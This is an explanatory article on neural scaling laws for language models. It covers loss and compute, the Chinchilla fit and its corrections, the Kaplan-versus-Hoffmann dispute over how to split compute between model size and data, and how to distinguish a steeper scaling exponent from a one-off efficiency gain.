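# Neural scaling laws and the risk of misreading a steeper curve

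## What a neural scaling law says

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the network's size, the amount of data it trains on, and the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known laws concern large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to estimate the error of a much more expensive model before paying to train it.

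The leading companies long kept the error figures for their own models private. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Several different things could cause such a change, and the first step in telling them apart is to understand the quantities in the formula.

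### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Words averaged 1.4 tokens in the web text that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The model is a very large arithmetic function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Given a sequence of tokens, the function returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in those experiments) comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model makes these predictions on a huge body of text. At each step, the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

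The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/4 gives 1.39. A model's loss is the average over many tokens, which for these two would be 1.04. These losses are in nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits, so the average here is 1.5 bits per token. Researchers measure the loss on held-out text, which the model did not train on, because a model can lower its loss on training text by memorising it. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million of their 23 billion tokens.

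Log-perplexity is another name for this per-token average, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A loss of 1.04 is therefore a perplexity of 2.83, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes perplexity as a measure of a model's "surprise" at real data. Pachocki prefers to talk about compression, and treats training a predictor as equivalent to training a compressor. Information theory shows that a program with access to the model's probabilities can compress a text to about the model's total loss on it, measured in bits, so a better predictor produces a smaller file.

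Real differences between models look tiny on this scale. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a news report on Pachocki's post, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's test text. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.69 to 2.48, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40%.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A simple count gives a good approximation. When a model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Over D tokens of training data the total is

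C ≈ 6ND.

The approximation leaves out some work that depends on how much text the model reads at once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a full count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the full count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

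Many current models use only part of the network for any one token. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion total parameters but 35 billion active ones, and N in 6ND is the active count. This is partly why a model's headline size is a poor guide to its training compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper, has said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to McCandlish's account in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. The 10^26 figure is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute.

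### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with a sum of three terms:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants.

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. Text is not fully determined by what precedes it, so even an ideal predictor could not reliably predict the next digit of a stranger's phone number. In theory, E is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty left after ideal prediction. The second term is the penalty for using a finite model, which cannot represent everything the ideal predictor would use. The third is the penalty for finite training on a finite sample. These two terms make up the reducible loss. The exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks, while A and B set how large it is to begin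 with.

The first published estimates of the constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of dots in one of the original charts. When they refitted the formula, they got noticeably different constants, mainly because the original fitting program had stopped too early.

| Constant | Role | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
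|---|---|---|---|
| E | irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | scale of the model-size penalty | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | exponent for model size | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
| B | scale of the data penalty | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | exponent for data | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's expected loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.974. Only about 8% of it is reducible. Scaling one input alone leaves the other's penalty in place, so a model with infinitely many parameters and the same 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.89.

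These levels hold only for one kind of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. GPT-3.5's figure of 0.99 can be far below the supposed floor of 1.82 without contradiction because OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code, while Hoffmann and colleagues used mostly web pages and books. Trends are more consistent across kinds of text than levels are. Kaplan and colleagues tested models on kinds of text the models had not been trained on and found that the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in parallel with the loss on the training text.

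### Why the curve is a straight line, and what that means for returns

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more data. The split that gives the lowest loss is the compute-optimal one. At that split, moving a little compute from data to parameters saves as much on one penalty as it costs on the other, which works out to αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two penalties therefore stay in fixed proportion as the budget grows, and the formula collapses into one with compute as its only input:

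L(C) = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β).

The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) leads to the same place. K is a constant, and γ, the scaling exponent for compute, is about 0.18 with the refitted values. Subtract E from both sides and take logarithms:

log(L − E) = log K − γ log C.

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −γ. The reducible loss falls along that line on a log-log plot, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by ten.

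A straight line on such a plot means diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.18, or 0.66, removing about a third of it. Each step therefore reduces the loss by less than the one before, while taking ten times as much compute. The table starts from Chinchilla, on the assumption that the refitted law continues to hold.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Total loss | Reducible loss | Apparent reducible loss if E is set 0.03 too high |
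|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 1.921 | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 1.863 | 0.046 | 0.016 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the total loss by less than 3%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

The last column shows why subtracting E requires care. Analysts don't observe E directly; they estimate it in the same fit as the other parameters. If an analyst sets E too high by 0.03, which is one standard error in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, successive tenfold steps appear to remove 42%, 47% and about 60% of the reducible loss. The plotted line bends downward as if returns were improving, even though the underlying law has not changed. Setting E too low bends the line the other way. The problem is worse for OpenAI's published figures because the entropy floor of the test text is unknown, as Pachocki concedes, according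 to 杨's summary.

### Where the formula comes from

Power laws in learning are older than large language models, but two papers made them a planning tool. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu used about 50 years of processor time to train networks on increasing amounts of data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power of the amount of data. Better network designs lowered the curve without changing its slope. Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, extended the pattern to model size and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They fitted the whole loss as a power law, without the constant E, and found an exponent of 0.05 for compute. They noted that the trend had to level off somewhere because language has non-zero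 entropy. Their exponent is not comparable with the 0.18 above, which describes only the reducible part of the loss. Later researchers added the constant because it fits better, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. The two most careful fits to language models also gave different answers about how to divide compute between model size and data.

Researchers found all of these regularities by fitting curves. From existing theory, Hestness and colleagues expected error to fall at least as fast as the inverse square root of the amount of data, an exponent of at least 0.5, but they measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

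Theorists have since partly explained these laws. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes one part of the loss to crowding. A model has to represent many more features than its internal width has room for, so the features interfere, and the resulting error shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. According to the blog post *scaling laws*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart (2026) predict the data exponent from two measurable statistics of a body of text, one of which is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. If this holds widely, it would give a reason to expect different data to produce different slopes.

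A line fitted in one range is not guaranteed to continue into the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to lower-compute training runs and used it to predict higher-compute ones. The formula fit the original runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

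### What the formula leaves out

The loss L is an average over tokens, and no term in the formula represents an ability such as writing a working program or finding a proof. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, just as smooth economic growth does not show the particular inventions behind it.

The formula also covers only pretraining. A pretrained model continues text, and later training turns it into something people can use. Much of that later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful answers or actions. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss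 does not depend on this stage, so two products built on the same pretrained model have the same pretraining loss, even if one has had a hundred times more reinforcement learning and is far better at mathematics. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, and one use is forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

A scaling law also leaves out calendar time. Its inputs are parameters, tokens and compute, while Cotra and Denain's chart of OpenAI's models plots release date on the horizontal axis. Converting between them requires knowing how fast the inputs grew. With γ at 0.18, a developer who multiplies compute by ten every two years removes about 19% of the reducible loss each year, while one who does it every year removes about 34%. The second developer's curve falls almost twice as fast over time, even though both developers follow the same line on the log-log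 plot.

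## Why the first rule for dividing compute between size and data was wrong

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats this choice as the core of the subject. Kaplan and colleagues gave the first influential answer in 2020. Their rule put too much of the budget into size, and for about two years the largest language models were several times too big for the compute used to train them.

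The best model size grows with compute as a power law, N ∝ C^a, where N now means the model size that gives the lowest loss for compute C. Since compute is about 6ND, the amount of training text D grows as C^(1−a). The allocation exponent a differs from the scaling exponent γ, which describes how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues put a at 0.73 in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put it close to 0.5 in 2022. Given ten times the compute, the 2020 rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and trains it on 1.9 times as much text, while the 2022 rule multiplies both by 3.2.

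The two rules don't differ much near the scale of the experiments, but the gap grows with compute. At 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives 2.9 billion. At about 576 times that compute, which DeepMind had used to train a model called Gopher, they give roughly 480 billion and 67 billion.

The 2022 rule keeps the number of tokens per parameter roughly constant, at about 20. Under the 2020 rule, that number falls by a factor of 2.9 with every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. The ratio was 1.1 for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and 0.5 for MT-NLG, which has 530 billion.

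Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their rule adds text so slowly that the predicted loss eventually drops below the lowest loss their own data law predicts for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. They speculated that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Gopher's training run, in late 2020, used about two-thirds of that compute. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, written two months after the Chinchilla paper, compares Kaplan's fitted loss curve with Hoffmann's and finds them similar over a certain range but very different beyond it. With the constants in that note, Kaplan's curve reaches a loss of 1.32 at 10^26 FLOP, well below the minimum of 1.69 in Hoffmann's formula.

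### Chinchilla's three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the allocation exponent in three ways.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first fixed model sizes and varied the amount of training text. The paper trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters four times each, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. Each run gave a curve of loss against compute used so far. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the paper identified the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and token count. Fitting a power law to those records gave a = 0.50, where a is the exponent relating the best model size to compute.

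The IsoFLOP method fixes the compute instead. The team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and at each one trained models of many sizes on as much text as the budget allowed. At 10^21 FLOP, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters can be trained on 167 billion tokens, but one with 10 billion on only 17 billion. Loss is higher when a model is too small or gets too little text, so the final losses at each budget form a valley when plotted against the logarithm of size. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a power law to the nine best sizes, which gave a = 0.49.

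For the parametric fit, they searched for the values of E, A, α, B and β in the loss formula that best reproduced the final losses from all these runs. They compared the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses using the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. Because such a search can settle on a poor answer, they started it from 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the procedure as still widely used. Calculus then gives the allocation exponent as a = β/(α + β), which came to 0.46.

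The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the parametric fit reuses the runs from the other two methods. The direct tests are more persuasive. At 10^21 FLOP, the team trained two models, one close to the size each rule recommended, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They then used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Some of that gain may have come from the team's switch to a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters.

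### The formula applied to Chinchilla and Gopher

The published constants show where Gopher lost out. The entries are rounded.

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Compute by 6ND, in FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Model-size penalty, 406.4/N^0.34 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
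| Data penalty, 410.7/D^0.28 | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.993 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by 0.031 and its smaller training set raises it by 0.088. The net increase of 0.057 is small next to a total loss of about 2, but 1.69 of that total is irreducible. Gopher's reducible loss is 23% higher than Chinchilla's.

### Where the first exponent came from

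Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan's team planned its runs for 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. The learning rate rose during a 3,000-step warm-up and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. The team used a model's loss partway through a run to estimate how well it would do with less text. But lowering the learning rate near the end of training reduces the loss, so a model measured 10 billion tokens into a 131-billion-token run has a higher loss than one whose run was planned to end at 10 billion. This made short training look less useful than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that planning for over 25% more steps than a run will take clearly raises its loss, but they did not show that this changes the allocation exponent.

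Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table can make up most of a small model but is a minor part of a large one. One of Kaplan's models, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 6.4 million parameters in the table and 0.4 million outside it. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table holds only about 5% of the parameters. Between those two models, the parameter count grows 3,750-fold without the table and about 230-fold with it.

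The omission inflates the growth in size and the growth in compute by the same factor. The allocation exponent is the logarithm of the growth in size divided by the logarithm of the growth in compute. Inflating both adds the same amount to the top and bottom of this fraction, which is below one, so the exponent moves closer to one. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with Kaplan's counting method and small model sizes, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

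Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanations on more than 900 real training runs. They first reproduced the steep rule and then corrected one thing at a time. Their starting point is higher than 0.73 because it corresponds to Kaplan's raw fit of 0.88, before Kaplan's team adjusted it for batch size, the amount of text the model reads between updates. These are the results on one of their two datasets.

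| Set-up | Allocation exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute in the last layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. This overlaps heavily with what Pearce and Song found, because the last layer has the same dimensions as the embedding table, and many models use the same weights for both.

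The warm-up also distorted the small runs. It lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which was as much text as some small models should have read in total. Those models had to train longer to get past it, so the best token count at small budgets came out too high. As a result, the count appeared to grow slowly with compute, and most of any added compute appeared to belong in model size. The batch size caused a similar problem. Kaplan's team used about half a million tokens per step, which left the smallest models with only a few hundred steps.

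Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by just 0.03, and the final set-up reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. These results are strong evidence against the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues gave. Decay substantially lowered the loss at every scale Porian and colleagues tried, but it had little effect on the best split between size and data. The evidence is limited because the effect attributed to each correction depends partly on the order in which the researchers made them, and because their largest model had 0.9 billion parameters.

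The schedule explanation came back in July 2026 in Diogo Almeida's blog post *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, which attributed the error to a bug. Almeida had worked on optimisation at OpenAI when the first law appeared. The fullest account is a sensational news article, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. It relays the argument that every model had the same token budget and that the decay to zero flattened the end of each loss curve, which made it look as though more text would not help. Kaplan and colleagues had also written that results at convergence were largely independent of the schedule, which discouraged anyone from checking. They had plotted that comparison for a model of just 3 million parameters.

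Almeida is right that the design was flawed, but the flattening probably didn't produce the exponent. Porian and colleagues found that the best training length at their budgets never exceeded 10 billion tokens, and by then a 131-billion-token cosine has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. The flat part of the curve comes much later. "Bug" is also a strong word for a schedule that Kaplan's team chose deliberately and described in the paper. In their caveats, they mention that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs and might have failed to tune some important setting. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a reply to the news coverage, reports that Almeida admits missing the problem too, and asks for a corrective note on the original paper.

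### An error in the correction

The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. Its parametric fit implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but its other two methods supported 20, the ratio the team had used to train Chinchilla. The reported interval for the allocation exponent was also oddly narrow, running only from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had just over 400.

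Both problems arose because the fitting program stopped too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed that it had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the result hundreds of times smaller, so further improvements looked negligible. The program stopped early again each time the team refitted the formula to estimate the uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the interval came out far too narrow. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at typical dataset sizes.

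The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a = 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical rule still holds. The worked example changes more. With the refitted constants, the predicted loss is 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher, a gap of 0.026. The published formula also correctly predicted a lower loss for Chinchilla, but it gave a gap of 0.057, more than twice as large.

Fitting a scaling law is still error-prone. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the IsoFLOP parabolas. In its noisy simulations, the standard parametric fit missed the true allocation exponent by up to 44%. The worst case matters because a laboratory usually runs a scaling study only once. The fit also depends on which training runs are used. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to models that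 all shared one ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicted the loss of models with other ratios. Hoffmann's formula accounted for 78% of the variation on average and Kaplan's for 50%.

### When fresh text runs out

Both rules assume that every token is new to the model. By Hoffmann's estimates, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. A developer who doesn't have enough text can repeat it, and each full pass through the text is called an epoch. Chinchilla's training included 3.4 epochs of Wikipedia, which made up a small part of its data.

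Muennighoff and colleagues made the first thorough study of repeated training data in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that training on the same text for up to about four epochs works nearly as well as training on the same amount of fresh text. After that, each pass helps less, and eventually extra compute barely helps. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a newer formula for training on repeated data and refits it to five published collections of runs, including those of Muennighoff and Hoffmann. For Hoffmann's runs, it uses points that Besiroglu and colleagues read off a chart, because DeepMind never released the raw IsoFLOP results.

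In November 2026, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, reached a conclusion that sounds like a return to 2020. They write U for the number of unique tokens and R for the number of epochs, and add a penalty for overfitting, which is the tendency to memorise the training text:

P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^g)^κ.

P, δ, g and κ are fitted constants. The penalty is zero on the first pass and grows with repetition and with the size of the model relative to its text. To reduce the penalty, they average the predictions of several models and use much stronger weight decay, which limits memorisation by pulling the parameters towards zero. With these changes, the loss on a fixed dataset keeps falling as compute grows, and the best model size keeps rising. For 5 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's ratio gives 250 billion parameters. At 10^29 FLOP, their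 law gives about 7,000 times as many, counting the parameters of all the averaged models.

This rule applies when text is limited and compute is plentiful, so it doesn't contradict Hoffmann's Chinchilla rule, which applies in the opposite case. The figure of 7,000 is much less certain than the direction. Vegesna and colleagues report that their rule for the training settings stays close to the best at 16 times the compute they fitted it on, but 10^29 FLOP is about 170,000 times what Chinchilla used.

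### What the mistake cost

The refitted formula can be used to estimate roughly how much compute developers wasted on individual models, by comparing the compute used for each model with the least that would reach the same predicted loss with a well-chosen split. By this estimate, OpenAI could have saved about 40% of GPT-3's training compute, DeepMind about half of Gopher's, and the developers of MT-NLG about two-thirds. These figures assume that a law fitted to DeepMind's text also holds for the other two developers' data. They are also sensitive to the formula's constants. With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, the estimate for Gopher rises to about three-quarters.

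The bottom of the IsoFLOP curve is fairly flat, which is why the losses aren't larger. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Gopher was outside that range, at about four times the best size.

An oversized model also costs more to run, since the compute for each generated token grows with the parameter count. For this reason, developers now often train smaller models on far more data. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter, accepting a higher training bill for a model that is cheap to run. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget.

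No one has measured how much compute the 2020 rule wasted in total. 新智元 claimed in a headline that a trillion units were wasted, but its article contains no calculation to support that figure, and *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traced another of the article's numbers to a reader's comment under Almeida's post. An estimate would require knowing which developers sized their models by the 2020 rule, how much compute each of them used, and what they would have built instead. Most of them have never published that information.

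## A steeper slope compared with a one-off gain in efficiency

Correcting the 2020 rule let developers reach a lower loss with the same compute. Better network designs, optimisers and data have the same effect. Some of these improvements save the same fraction of compute at every scale, while others save a larger fraction as training runs grow. The two kinds lead to very different forecasts, but developers can't distinguish them by testing at a single scale.

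The difference lies in which constant changes in the law for reducible loss,

R(C) = k·C^(−γ),

where k sets the height of the curve. A one-off gain in efficiency lowers k and leaves γ alone. A steeper slope is a larger γ. A new method can change both, and "method" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the data.

The compute multiplier is the compute the old method needs for a given loss, divided by the compute the new method needs. If the new method lowers k to k′, setting the two losses equal gives

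C_old / C_new = (k/k′)^(1/γ).

The right-hand side doesn't contain C, so the multiplier is the same at every scale, and on a log-log plot the new line runs parallel to the old one. When the exponent is small, a small drop in loss is equivalent to a large saving in compute. Lowering k by 10% gives a multiplier of 1.8 if γ is 0.18, the refitted Chinchilla value, and 8.2 if γ is 0.05.

If the new method instead raises the exponent to γ′, the two lines cross at some compute C0, and the multiplier becomes

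C_old / C_new = (C_new/C0)^(γ′/γ − 1).

The advantage of a steeper slope grows with compute for as long as both power laws hold. A series of one-off gains can also steepen a curve plotted against calendar time, which is one reason OpenAI's 2026 figures are hard to interpret.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose the exponent γ is 0.05 for the old method and 0.06 for the new one. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute, which is about a million times as much with the old method and about 100,000 times as much with the new one. The table sets the reducible loss to 1 where the curves cross.

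| Compute, relative to C0 | Reducible loss, γ = 0.05 | Reducible loss, γ = 0.06 | Compute multiplier of the steeper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.58 | 1.74 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 16 |

Below C0, the steeper method is worse. At a hundredth of C0, the old method reaches the same loss with only 40% of the compute the steeper method needs. A researcher with a limited budget who compared the two at that scale would reject the one that is better above C0.

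The crossing point is also hard to predict. If the steeper method's reducible loss is 1% higher in a small test, the curves cross at 2.7 times the test's compute. If it is 5% higher, they cross at about 130 times, and if it is 10% higher, at about 14,000 times. Testing at several sizes helps, but a tenfold increase in compute changes the ratio of the two reducible losses by only 2.3%, and run-to-run noise can easily exceed that. Distinguishing a steeper slope from a one-off gain therefore takes a statistical test.

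### From recurrent networks to transformers

Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) assigned that change a single efficiency multiplier of about 7. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) let the multiplier vary with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent design, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted scaling exponents of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017, the fitted lines give a multiplier of 77.

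Gundlach and colleagues then reconstructed the total gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. At 2023 compute budgets, they found a factor of 3,360, of which the move to transformers accounts for 352. At 10^16 FLOP, the total could be only about 20. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from a few whose benefits grew as compute budgets increased.

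The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest transformer in the study took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train by the 6ND count, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times that. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curves are fixed to match the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. LSTMs have also had far less tuning at scale than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

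A multiplier can grow with scale even when the network and its training data stay the same, as the correction of Kaplan's rule shows. That rule adds text so slowly that, with Hoffmann's published constants, the data penalty falls only as C^(−0.076), while a balanced split makes the whole reducible loss fall as C^(−0.154). The data penalty dominates at large scales, and Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from rebalancing at 3.7 times by 2023. Fixing a mistake like this steepens the loss curve, but only to the slope it should already have had.

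The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency multiplier for these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

That constant 2 is in doubt. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models rises with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20. These estimates conflict, since an advantage that rises with compute should be larger at 10^22 FLOP than at 10^20.

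### Changing the exponent within the transformer

Hestness and colleagues found that better designs do not change the slope, and this had become the conventional view. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues challenged it in September 2026 in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They trained eight versions of the transformer on public web text, using about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP per run, and fitted a separate scaling law to each.

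A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes up the stack. Chen and colleagues changed this design in three ways. The boundary operator rescales the list at set points and adds back the output of the earliest blocks. Recursion, or looping, passes the list through the same middle blocks more than once. Model growth starts training with a shallower network and deepens it partway through, either by looping the middle blocks more often or by copying them and training the copies separately.

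| Version | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOP | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper stack | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Deeper stack and boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Deeper stack, boundary operator and growth by copying | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Making the stack deeper brings a one-off gain, while the other changes bring gains that grow with scale. Looping alone did not raise the exponent. Giving each pass its own weights instead of reusing one set brought another one-off gain, saving 6% to 8% of compute at both ends of the range. Chen and colleagues remark that one-off gains are more common.

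The fitted exponent rose 5%, from 0.1113 for the standard transformer to 0.1168 for the best version. The standard error of each slope is below 0.001, but this treats the irreducible loss as known. All eight fits use the same irreducible loss, estimated from the standard transformer. If that estimate were too high, the slopes for versions with lower loss would look steeper than they are. The rising multipliers are better evidence of a steeper slope because they compare the compute needed to reach the same total loss, and so hardly depend on the estimate.

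As a further test, the team trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with growth at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. This supports the new method's curve, but the team did not train a standard transformer at that scale, so the reported multiplier of 1.8 depends on an extrapolated baseline. The team projects a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

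Tuning can hide an effect this small or exaggerate it. When Chen and colleagues gave the boundary-operator version the standard transformer's settings, its advantage stayed constant instead of growing. When they kept each version's learning rate fixed at all sizes, the looped and grown models looked better than they should have, because this hurt the standard transformer most. They also found that Muon, a newer optimiser, lost part of its advantage over the usual one as models grew in both width and depth, whereas earlier work had reported a constant saving.

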